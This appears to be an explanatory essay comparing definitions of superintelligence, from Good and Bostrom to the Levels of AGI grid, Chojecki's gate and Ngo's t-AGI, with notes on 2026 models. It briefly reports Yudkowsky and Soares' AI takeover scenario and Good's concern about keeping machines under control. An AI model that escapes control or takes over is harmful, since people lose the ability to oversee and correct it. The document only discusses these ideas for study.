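# Defining superintelligence: superhuman performance, total compute and the Kardashev scale

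## What a definition of superintelligence has to settle

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most people use the word to mean artificial intelligence (AI) that has advanced beyond matching humans, but an enhanced human brain could in principle qualify too. Writers disagree about how to recognise a superintelligence. Some compare it with humans, some try to measure intelligence without reference to humans, and others consider how much computation or energy a mind or civilisation can use, rather than how well it performs.

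### Good's machine and Bostrom's intellect

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the idea later known as the technological singularity to this passage. Good thought the machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell its makers how to keep it under control. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and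 Skipper, quotes both the claim and its condition.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom largely gave the word "superintelligence" its present meaning. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) applied it to an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. He left open whether the intellect runs on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he tentatively reworded the definition to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Bostrom (2016) repeat this wording in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

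The three definitions differ in how much they require of the machine and in which humans they compare it with. Good required superiority in all intellectual activities, Bostrom only in practically or virtually all. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good's machine is by definition better at it than any person. Bostrom's wording allows a superintelligence to be mediocre at machine design, if that is one of its few weaknesses. An argument from Bostrom's definition to an intelligence explosion therefore needs the added premise that a superintelligence would be better than humans at designing machines. That premise is probably easy to grant, but it is a claim about what machines will be like and doesn't follow from the definition. The human comparison has also changed, from "any man however clever" to the best human brains and then, in 2014, to just humans.

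### Five choices

Anyone who defines superintelligence by comparison with people has to decide which tasks count, which people to compare it with, how large the margin must be, what time and resources to allow, and what counts as one system. Writers often make some of these decisions implicitly.

A definition of superintelligence has to settle how wide a range of tasks a system must do well. A satnav plans a route faster than any taxi driver, but nobody calls it superintelligent, because planning routes is all it does. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level machines, excludes two much more impressive programs for the same reason: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Excluding specialists is easier than deciding how broad a system's abilities must be. *Superintelligence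 Reading Group*, part of an online discussion of Bostrom's book, lists some possible meanings of "human-level": able to do everything a person can earn money by doing, everything a person is good for, or only mental tasks, perhaps even including daydreaming.

Even the word "most" is ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines able to carry out "most human professions", and later conceded that they might have done better to specify whether they meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people do. If a handful of jobs such as driving, cleaning and selling employ half the workforce, a machine could meet one definition and fall far short of the other.

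Changing which humans a system is compared with can reverse the verdict just as easily. Someone who runs ten kilometres in forty minutes is faster than almost everyone on her street but slower than every professional. Müller and Bostrom used the phrase "a typical human" in their survey, and one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Good, and Bostrom in his earlier work, had the most gifted individuals in mind. Genewein and colleagues go further and compare a superintelligence with large groups of experts.

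A definition also has to settle how large the margin over humans must be. "Far", "much" and "greatly" don't specify a number, and it is not clear that a number would help. *Superintelligence 5*, a later instalment of the same reading group, introduces Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence with the example of bakers, who can outdo one another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. "Ten times as fast" and "ten times as many" have plain meanings, but "ten times as good" does not, and the instalment notes that it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of an intelligence by any particular factor.

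"Greatly exceeds" might also cover a very wide range of abilities. In the model of machine progress that *Superintelligence 6* summarises from Bostrom's book, AI passes the human level, later becomes as capable in one system as all of human civilisation, and only then reaches "strong superintelligence". At the low end, Genewein and colleagues grant that a machine that only matched human experts, but did so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably already be a kind of superintelligence. It would exceed any single person in breadth, since no one is an expert at everything.

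Comparisons between people and machines depend on what each is allowed to use, such as extra time or reference books. For the machine, the difficult limit to set is its budget. *Superintelligence Reading Group* distinguishes a machine that does a human's work at any price from one that does it at the price of a human, and points out that their immediate social effects would be quite different. The gap between the two may not last. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively in their view, that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that trend held, a machine that today costs a thousand times a worker's wage would cost about as much as the worker in five years.

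A definition that compares machines with humans has to settle what technology the humans may use. People with better tools and schooling can do more, so a standard based on human performance keeps rising. Genewein and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which humans match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. To rule this out, they allow the humans ten years and the technology of 2010, and require the machine to beat them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The choice of 2010 is arbitrary, but the definition needs some date to keep the human standard fixed.

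A definition has to settle what counts as one system, which is the choice writers most often leave unstated. A supermarket chain as a whole has more knowledge about selling groceries than anyone on its staff, but few people would call it a mind. In 1998, Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Superintelligence 5* makes a similar observation about the American retailer Target. If someone steals chewing gum, an employee can react as quickly as any other person, but any thinking by the company itself, in the procedures and incentives that put an employee there, happened beforehand, perhaps over months.

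Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances (running copies of a program) acting in parallel. This need not contradict Bostrom, who allowed for an ensemble of networked computers. Copies that share whatever each of them learns are more closely integrated than the staff of a firm, though less closely than the parts of a brain. Neither text specifies how closely integrated copies must be to count as one system. A million cooperating copies, each about as able as a person, may well be a superintelligence if they count as one system, but not if they count as a million.

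### AGI, compute and watts

Most discussions treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, as a milestone before superintelligence. Authors differ on which human to use as the benchmark. Genewein and colleagues use the median human, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start, because current AI models already are and lack only generality. Müller and Bostrom avoided "AGI" and other existing terms so that their survey would not seem to belong to any particular camp. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

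"Compute", used as a noun, means computation treated as a resource that people can buy, stockpile and use. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in a format that lets a computer handle very large and very small values. FLOP measure an amount, like kilometres, and FLOP per second measure a rate, like kilometres per hour. A machine that runs at 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and a machine a tenth as fast needs ten days to reach the same total. The computation that went into making an AI system is an amount, while the speed at which the system can think is a rate.

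The watt, the unit of power, is also a rate. One watt is one joule of energy per second. An electric kettle draws around two thousand watts and a human brain around twenty. More efficient chips perform more operations per joule, so converting watts to FLOP per second requires knowing the hardware.

### Three families of answer, and why it matters which one a speaker has in mind

Definitions like Good's and Bostrom's compare a system's performance with that of humans. A second family scores performance without reference to humans. For example, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter average an agent's success over every task a computer could in principle set, giving simpler tasks more weight. The third family measures the resources a system or civilisation controls, in FLOP or watts. Its best-known member is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use.

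A machine can count as superintelligent under one family of definitions but not another. Bostrom's 1998 paper uses two of these families. He defined superintelligence by performance, but much of his forecast concerned hardware. He estimated the brain's processing rate at 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second and asked when computers would catch up. He added that superintelligence also needs software. A computer with the processing rate of a thousand brains but no useful software would rank high on a measure of resources without meeting a performance definition.

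Disagreements about timing often begin with the choice of threshold. Müller and Bostrom asked the same 170 respondents about two. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040. Asked how soon after that a machine would exist that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions", respondents gave median estimates of a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. The forecasts are more than a decade old, and fewer than a third of those invited replied, so they are poor evidence of when either machine will arrive. But they show that experts thought decades might separate two developments that a newspaper might well report under the same name.

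The survey also uses the term "superintelligence" a little loosely. Müller and Bostrom report the answers about the stronger machine as expectations about superintelligence, although "most professions" is a weaker requirement than the "virtually all domains" of Bostrom's book. A machine that far outperformed everyone in six out of ten professions would meet the survey's requirement but fall well short of the book's.

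People can disagree about whether superintelligence is near even when they agree on the facts. Suppose one person defines superintelligence as a machine that beats any individual expert at nearly all desk work, and another defines it as a machine that beats an entire research field given ten years. They could agree on every measurement of today's AI and every forecast of future AI, and one would still call superintelligence near while the other called it remote. No experiment would settle their disagreement. They would have to notice that they were defining the word differently.

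The same problem arises in arguments about danger, where more is at stake. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a sceptical review of Bostrom's book, reconstructs the book's main argument as a series of premises, the first of which is that a superintelligence in the 2014 sense is likely to arrive in the foreseeable future. Evidence that machines will soon match a typical office worker does not establish that premise, because it concerns a much lower level of ability. Showing that no machine will soon outthink humanity at everything also does not rule out harm from a narrower one. A system that was superb at breaking into computer networks and poor at everything else would not be a superintelligence under any of Good's or Bostrom's definitions, but it could still do a great deal of harm.

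## Superhuman performance across nearly all domains

Testing a machine against Bostrom's 2014 definition requires a way to grade its performance in each domain and a rule for how many domains it may fail.

### Grading a single domain

Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work that covers AI safety, defines five grades of performance. A subhuman system does worse than most people. A par-human system does about as well as most people, though better in some places and worse in others. A weakly superhuman system usually beats any human and always beats most of them, like a chess program that usually beats the world champion and never loses to a club player. A strongly superhuman system is better than all humans by a significant margin. An optimal system performs as well as anything could.

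Arbital's definition requires a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. It includes "optimal" because people can already do some tasks perfectly, such as spelling common words or adding up a shopping bill. In tic-tac-toe, two careful players always draw, so no machine can beat a careful human player. If the definition required strongly superhuman performance in every domain, no machine could meet it.

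Whether a task has a ceiling depends on what counts as part of it. Arbital points out that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent. It could only draw within the rules, but it could do far better than any human player if actions outside the rules counted too.

*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) sets a much lower bar, which it defines in game-theoretic terms. A superhuman system must outperform a representative human player in at least one game, do no worse than that player in any other, and never use a strategy that experts judge to be below average. A machine that beat humans at chess and tied with them at everything else would qualify, whereas Arbital accepts a tie only where nobody could do better.

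It is often hard to know whether a performance is optimal. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough to work out completely, but nobody knows the best possible diagnosis for a given set of symptoms. Arbital also describes a way to test for superintelligence without knowing the best possible performance. A superintelligence might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no human should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low, because it would already have made any correction a human could think of. Similarly, if a machine chooses a plan to maximize some quantity U, and a person can find even one alternative that would produce more U on average, the machine probably isn't superintelligent. Failing to find an improvement is weaker evidence that the machine is superintelligent, since people may not have looked hard enough.

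### The Levels of AGI grid

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade whole systems as well as single skills. Their "Levels of AGI" grid has one axis for performance, or how well a system does compared with people, and another for generality, or the range of tasks it does that well. In 2023 they filled it in as follows.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
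|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none yet |
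| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein shapes), Stockfish (chess) | none yet; this cell is artificial superintelligence |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine that writes English is compared with fluent writers of English. The gap between Level 4 and Level 5 can be large. If a million people translate professionally, ten thousand of them are in the top 1%. A Level 4 translation system could be worse than nearly all of those ten thousand, while a Level 5 system has to be better than all of them. Level 5 does not specify a margin, so a system slightly better than the best human gets the same grade as one that is vastly better, and the grid has no equivalent of Bostrom's "greatly".

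A general system's level is the minimum it achieves across most tasks, so it may be superhuman at some things and still rate as Competent overall. Morris and colleagues don't specify what proportion of tasks it has to pass. They expect the figure to be very high but probably not 100%, because individual people also perform unevenly and still count as generally intelligent. They also leave open whether some tasks should be required, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

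The generality axis has only two categories, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. The criticism seems fair, since a system that is superhuman at half of all office work fits neither category well.

Writers disagree about what to call a system like AlphaFold, which is far ahead of people but too narrow to be a superintelligence. Morris and colleagues call it "Superhuman Narrow AI". The physician John Sotos uses "savant" for any system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, including protein-folding predictors and pocket calculators. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he rejects "narrow superintelligence" because it is wordier and muddies Bostrom's term. The online discussion *Why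 are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?* raises the same worry by asking whether Deep Blue or a calculator would count.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building a superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes their description of superintelligence as AI that exceeds "every human at almost every mental task". This definition resembles Level 5 of the grid, with "almost every" in place of "most".

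On the book's website, in *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish two stages, "superhuman AI" and "superintelligent AI". A superhuman AI has whatever general ability separates humans from chimpanzees and is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, though top humans might still win at a few tasks. A superintelligent AI far exceeds human intelligence, so that neither individuals nor real groups of people can compete with it "in any practically important domain".

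The second definition is stricter than the first in two ways: it requires a larger margin, and it allows weaknesses only in domains of no practical importance. Someone still has to decide which domains those are. Yudkowsky and Soares call these definitions very rough but think they are good enough for the book's purposes. The book mostly uses the two terms interchangeably, but its takeover scenario begins with AI that is only slightly smarter than people.

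*Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, another page on the site, addresses the objection that intelligence consists of many separate skills. If one of two sisters composes better music and the other writes better novels, it is hard to call either smarter. But if one is better at one thing and the other at two thousand, the page argues, it is silly to insist that they are equally smart. This answer is reasonable when one sister leads in nearly every skill. It helps less with a machine that has a few serious weaknesses, because the verdict then depends on how one counts skills.

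### Chojecki's gate

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) replaces words such as "greatly" and "virtually all" with numbers. Its scale runs from AAI-0 (fixed automation) to AAI-5 (superintelligence) and, unlike Kardashev's, is not based on energy.

Chojecki groups test tasks into families, which correspond roughly to domains, and gives every attempt a quality score between 0 and 1. The machine and a team of human experts do the same tasks under the same constraints. The machine's standardised margin in a family is

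m = (machine's mean score − experts' mean score) ÷ (s ÷ √n),

where n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between machine and experts. The quantity s ÷ √n is the standard error, which shows how far the average difference might be off because of the particular tasks in the sample. Chojecki suggests that the machine should need a margin of at least 2 to pass a family. This roughly matches the usual 95% standard of statistical significance.

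Suppose a family has 100 tasks, the machine leads by 0.02 on average and s is 0.08. The standard error is 0.008, so the margin is 2.5 and the machine passes. With only 25 tasks, the same lead gives a standard error of 0.016 and a margin of 1.25, so the machine fails. A machine that leads by an average of 0.30 on five tasks, with s at 0.4, also fails, with a margin of about 1.7. The margin therefore measures how confident an examiner can be that the machine is ahead, but not how far ahead it is, which is what "greatly exceeds" refers to. An examiner could add a minimum lead, such as 0.2, but would have to justify that number.

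Coverage is the share of families in which the machine passes, and Chojecki requires at least 95%. The same gate also requires a margin of at least 2 in every family, so any machine that meets it has 100% coverage. Chojecki notices this and keeps the 95% "as a reminder". A machine that passes 19 families out of 20 would meet the 95% requirement but still fail the gate.

Requiring a machine to pass every family also makes the result sensitive to luck unless the test is very large. A machine whose true lead is 2.5 standard errors in each of 20 families would fail any given family about three times in ten because of chance in the choice of tasks. If the families' results were independent, it would pass all 20 less than one time in a thousand. With four times as many tasks in each family, the same lead would be 5 standard errors, and the machine would pass all 20 about 97% of the time.

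Beating the experts is the first of six conditions for AAI-5. The machine must also show non-diminishing returns to self-improvement in at least 80% of families, and score at least 0.9 on coordination, on the accuracy of its stated probabilities and, if it is a robot, on physical action. It must do good work with few resources, keep adding useful tools and improvements to itself, and have advanced two set steps beyond the level for full AGI. A machine that outperformed every expert at everything but had stopped improving would not qualify as AAI-5, though it would still be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, which concerns a system's current ability.

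### Seventeen domains out of twenty

Sotos illustrates his definitions with diagrams in which each of 20 domains is a spoke and a grey circle marks human performance. His hypothetical superintelligence is outside the circle in all but three. For example, if humans scored 50 out of 100 in every domain, such a machine might score 90 in 17 of them and 20 in fiction, poetry and plays.

Sotos would count this profile as superintelligent, because he treats 17 out of 20 as "virtually all". It fails Chojecki's gate because coverage is only 85%, and it fails Arbital's definition because the machine is subhuman in three domains. The Levels of AGI grid can't be applied without a pass percentage. Yudkowsky and Soares could call the machine superhuman, but superintelligent only if literature had no practical importance.

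The machine would pass comfortably if judged by its average score. Its mean is 79.5 against the human 50, and even zeros in all three weak domains would lower the mean only to 76.5. Chojecki's overall index of ability uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so very low scores reduce it more than they reduce an ordinary average. The machine's geometric mean is about 72. If it scored 1 instead of 20 in the weak domains, its geometric mean would be about 46, which is below the human level, and a single zero would make it zero.

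The Artificial Analysis (2026) Intelligence Index is an average of this kind. Version 5, published in October, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, so a model could score zero in coding and still reach 75. This is not a fault in an index meant for comparing models, but it makes the index a poor test for superintelligence.

Whether the 17-of-20 machine passes also depends on how the domains are divided, so someone could choose divisions that give the result they want without any change in the machine's abilities. Merging its three weak domains, fiction, poetry and plays, into "creative writing" gives 17 out of 18, or 94.4%, just short of the threshold. If mathematics is then split into algebra, geometry and number theory, the machine passes with 19 out of 20, exactly 95%. Starting from the original 20 domains and splitting each of the three weak ones in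 two gives 17 out of 23, or 74%.

Chojecki's stricter wording requires success in every domain, so people can't offset weak domains by adding strong ones, but they can still hide a weak domain by grouping it with strong ones. If they group fiction, where the machine scores 20, with legal drafting and technical manuals, where it scores 90, in a family called "prose", the machine averages about 67, well above the human score of 50. The mixed scores increase the standard error, so the machine would need more tasks to reach a margin of 2, but with enough of them it would pass.

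Adding tasks that no human can do has a similar effect. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might communicate with animals, and a machine with any success at that would outperform all humans. If the list included many such tasks, a machine could outperform humans on much of it without getting better at anything people do.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls performance definitions unstable because people can enlarge or narrow the set of tasks after seeing the results, and the party making a claim often chooses the set. One remedy is to fix the domains in advance. Chojecki requires examiners to use one fixed set of tasks and publish the thresholds beforehand. But developers can train a system for a fixed test. Morris and colleagues prefer a "living benchmark", a standard set of test tasks to which testers keep adding. A sensible compromise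 might be to fix the list of domains and let sceptics choose new tasks within each.

Counting domains gives each one equal weight, even if the list is fair. On a list of 20, a machine that was weak only at crosswords, limericks and wine tasting would score 17, the same as one that couldn't plan, learn from experience or notice its own mistakes. The second machine would probably struggle to do useful work in the other 17 domains without help, because long projects in almost any field depend on those three abilities.

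### Counting only the valuable domains

Some test designers choose domains by economic value. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a benchmark covering 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law, biology and AI self-improvement. They left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect AI companies to earn most of their early revenue elsewhere. They argue that anyone tracking the best models should look at the fields where those models will have the most impact.

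This is a reasonable way to forecast revenue, but it changes what "domains of interest" means. A machine could lead in all 11 fields and still be unable to run a town council or comfort a grieving friend. Morris and colleagues want tests to include tasks with social and artistic value as well as economic value. They add that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price even when they help people succeed at paid work.

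If a system does expert-quality work across most paid mental jobs, requiring it to excel at poetry too may look like avoiding an obvious fact. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* considers this practical argument the best defence of performance definitions. The argument supports the claim that the system will transform the economy, but it doesn't show that the system exceeds humans in virtually all domains.

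### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

Today's AI models have jagged capabilities, meaning that they are far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* predicts this for any AI near the human level, because abilities that go together in people need not do so in machines. Current systems are more than competent assistants, but on the published evidence none meets the standard definition of superintelligence, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still describes superintelligence as a future development.

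Mathematics is the clearest case of strength. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September, then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. The result shows that the model can solve problems that would defeat almost everyone, but not that it surpasses mathematicians as a group, since the people who set the problems knew the answers. The model is also now at the top of the test, so the test can't measure how much further its ability goes.

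Unsolved problems don't have this limitation. Epoch AI also ran GPT-6 Astra, with a fixed budget, on 68 open problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved two. No human had solved any of the 68, so the two solutions went beyond what mathematicians had managed, and a score far below 97.6% doesn't put the model behind people. Because the budget was fixed, the run doesn't show what the model could do with more computing time.

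Genewein and colleagues cite other mathematical results, from AI runs that produced a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and hundreds of manuscripts in one batch. In November, the commentator Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He says that Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, to 76,000. This report is second-hand, but if the proof holds, it is superhuman in the sense that people had tried and failed for more than a century, although a human shares the credit. The same post describes AI as still "remarkably bad" at writing.

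ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to work out for itself what to do. Humans solve all of the environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a different harness, which included features OpenAI designed for managing the model's working memory. The first score shows a weakness at something people can do, but the second suggests that better surrounding software can remove most of it. Whether the system has this weakness therefore depends on whether that software counts as part of the system. Neither score could show that the model is strongly superhuman at solving the environments, because humans already solve them all.

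Long projects are a different kind of test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI reported that its AI agents had needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Since this counts only successes, the agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks on their own. The figure is evidence against calling them superintelligent, at least where a person intervened because they saw a better way to proceed. But a person might also have intervened only to grant a permission or clarify what they wanted. The figure also doesn't show that a person working alone would have done better or finished sooner.

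The newest models are still uneven in this way. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Zvi, in *AI #195*, puts it level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one general index and three points behind on another. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank it first on their benchmark but call it bad at software engineering. When they launched the benchmark earlier that month, the best model scored 12%. A low score doesn't by itself show that a model is worse than human experts, who might also find the tasks very hard.

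Noam Brown of OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains", which is a much weaker claim than "virtually all". Zvi quotes him in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted it to do. This is one commentator's judgement, though he says most of the feedback he has seen is also negative. Most people manage to understand requests many times a day, and a machine that is bad at this will often need someone to check that it has solved the right problem.

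## Which humans a superintelligence must surpass

Whether a machine counts as superintelligent depends on its reference group, the humans it has to outperform. Writers have proposed the median person, the best expert in each field, a large organisation and humanity as a whole. A machine that outperforms every individual surgeon may still do worse than a large hospital, and one that outperforms the hospital may still do worse than the whole medical profession.

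### One person at a time

The median person sets a low standard for skilled work, because most people have never learned most skills. The median adult can't write software, read Hungarian or remove an appendix, so a machine that did all three badly would still surpass them. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) argues that beating "most humans" at coding or chess isn't well defined, because laypeople have so little experience of either. He compares machines with experts instead. The median person is a more useful benchmark for things that nearly everyone practises, such as following a conversation.

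Nobody is the best expert in more than a field or two, so a machine that matched the best expert in every field would be unlike any human. In Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre sets "full" AGI at this level, requiring it to perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts and to acquire new skills. He suggests imagining the ten most competent people you know of combined into one person who speaks 100 languages, never tires and works for less than the minimum wage.

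Aguirre's AGI is far more capable than the median-level AGI of Genewein and colleagues. Two forecasters who both say that superintelligence will follow AGI within two years are predicting very different amounts of progress if one starts from the median person and the other from the best experts.

### How long the humans get

Ngo defines a "t-AGI" as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. A one-second AGI must beat them at recognising objects in pictures and telling whether sentences are grammatical. A one-hour AGI must beat them at sitting exams and diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup, writing a new operating system and making scientific discoveries. Ngo expects the first system to reach any of these levels will be far better than any human at tasks a hundred times shorter.

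*Clarifying and predicting AGI* argues that a one-year AGI would beat experts at basically everything. Some projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, take people much longer, but it claims that they can almost always be broken into parts that don't require an understanding of the whole. This seems to be the weakest step in the framework. In mathematics, finding the right parts is often most of the work, and the person who finds them may need to understand the whole problem. One reader objected that learning a field, such as surgery, takes people longer than a year.

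The time limit applies only to the humans. Ngo lets the machine take as long as it needs and ignores how much compute it uses, because he expects any machine that can do a task to need only a negligible share of the world's compute.

Another reader pointed out that an expert's one-second answer may depend on years of thought. The physicist Ed Witten could instantly answer questions about string theory that no AI of the time could answer. Ngo replied that a month of original research counts as a one-month task, and that it would be unfair to quiz a machine on whatever one expert had happened to study. His reply is reasonable, but it requires someone to judge how much of an expert's past work belongs to the task.

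To cover groups, Ngo defines a "(t,n)-AGI" as a system that beats any group of n humans working together for time t. Adding people helps much more with some tasks than with others. A thousand doctors with an hour to diagnose one patient would probably do little better than five, but a thousand translators could draft a translation of a long novel in that hour. Ngo typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo the entire human population working together for a year.

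### A research field with the technology of 2010

Genewein and colleagues also compare a superintelligence with groups, partly to avoid distinguishing precisely between individuals and collectives. They judge a group by the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size. This prevents a machine from qualifying just because large groups are hard to coordinate. For example, 20,000 people writing a sonnet together would probably do it badly, so the machine must write a better one than the best poet among them.

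Genewein and colleagues ask for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem, about as many as work in a specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts get ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010, and the machine gets a year or less. These figures are meant as an illustration, not an exact threshold.

Fixing the technology at its 2010 level keeps the human benchmark from moving as tools improve, but it also makes the comparison impossible to run, because 20,000 experts would have to forget everything they have learned since 2010 and then work together for ten years. The best available evidence probably comes from problems that a large field had already worked on for a decade without success. This evidence is imperfect because real fields divide their attention among many problems and coordinate badly, so the ideal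 group might have succeeded where the real field failed. The fixed date also makes the definition less informative about how the machine compares with the people who will live alongside it, since they will have much better tools than anyone had in 2010.

Genewein and colleagues consider a "human obsolescence" definition that needs no date. It counts a system as superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. In chess, for example, a grandmaster is obsolete as a partner if their advice no longer improves a program's play. This bar is higher than the first one, perhaps much higher, because people with AI tools might still improve the performance of a system that already outperforms any group without such tools.

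They set the definition aside partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would have no role left. Even if people could add nothing to the system's thinking, they would still decide which problems were worth solving, and someone would still have to use the system to produce results that people find worthwhile.

### Humanity as a whole

Aguirre defines superintelligence as an AI system that far surpasses human capabilities across all domains and outperforms "collective human expertise", whether in generality, quality, speed or some other way. As a bare minimum, he suggests picturing many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well. He doesn't specify how long the humans have or how they organise themselves. If "collective human expertise" means everything that experts know, a system could largely meet the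 standard by learning it all, but the standard is much higher if the phrase means everything that experts could achieve by working together.

Some contributors to the online forum LessWrong use "overwhelming superintelligence" for a system that is overwhelmingly smarter than all of humanity combined. They want a separate term because people increasingly use "superintelligence" for systems that beat humans at only some things. Others object that the new term describes more than the system's intelligence, because whether an AI overwhelms people also depends on their defences.

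Contributors to the same discussion suggest comparing machines only with the part of humanity's intelligence that people can actually coordinate, since humanity never applies all of it to one problem. This also makes a large difference to Ngo's definition, because eight billion people who cooperated perfectly for a year would be much harder to surpass than the actual eight billion, who spend most of the year on other things and often work against one another.

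| Reference group | Definition | Time for the humans | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median person | AGI, Genewein and colleagues | not specified | today's |
| Most experts, individually | t-AGI, Ngo | t | not specified |
| Top experts in every field | full AGI, Aguirre | not specified | not specified |
| Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues | ten years | 2010 |
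| Eight billion people together | superintelligence, Ngo | one year | not specified |
| Collective human expertise | superintelligence, Aguirre | not specified | not specified |

A smaller group can be a stricter test if it has more time. Ngo's eight billion humans have one year, or eight billion person-years of work, while 10,000 experts working for a decade have only 100,000. But if a problem takes ten years of steps that each depend on the one before, the experts can solve it and the eight billion run out of time. A machine could therefore beat all of humanity over one year and still fail to beat 10,000 experts over ten.

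### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". A commenter quotes all three definitions in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

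The reference group differs between these definitions. A speed superintelligence has to outpace a human mind, but a collective one has to outperform every existing cognitive system, presumably including companies and scientific communities. Without that requirement, a large company might already qualify, since it can do many things that no individual can. The same chapter describes superintelligences in general as outperforming "the best current human minds", which is more specific than "humans" in the book's best-known definition.

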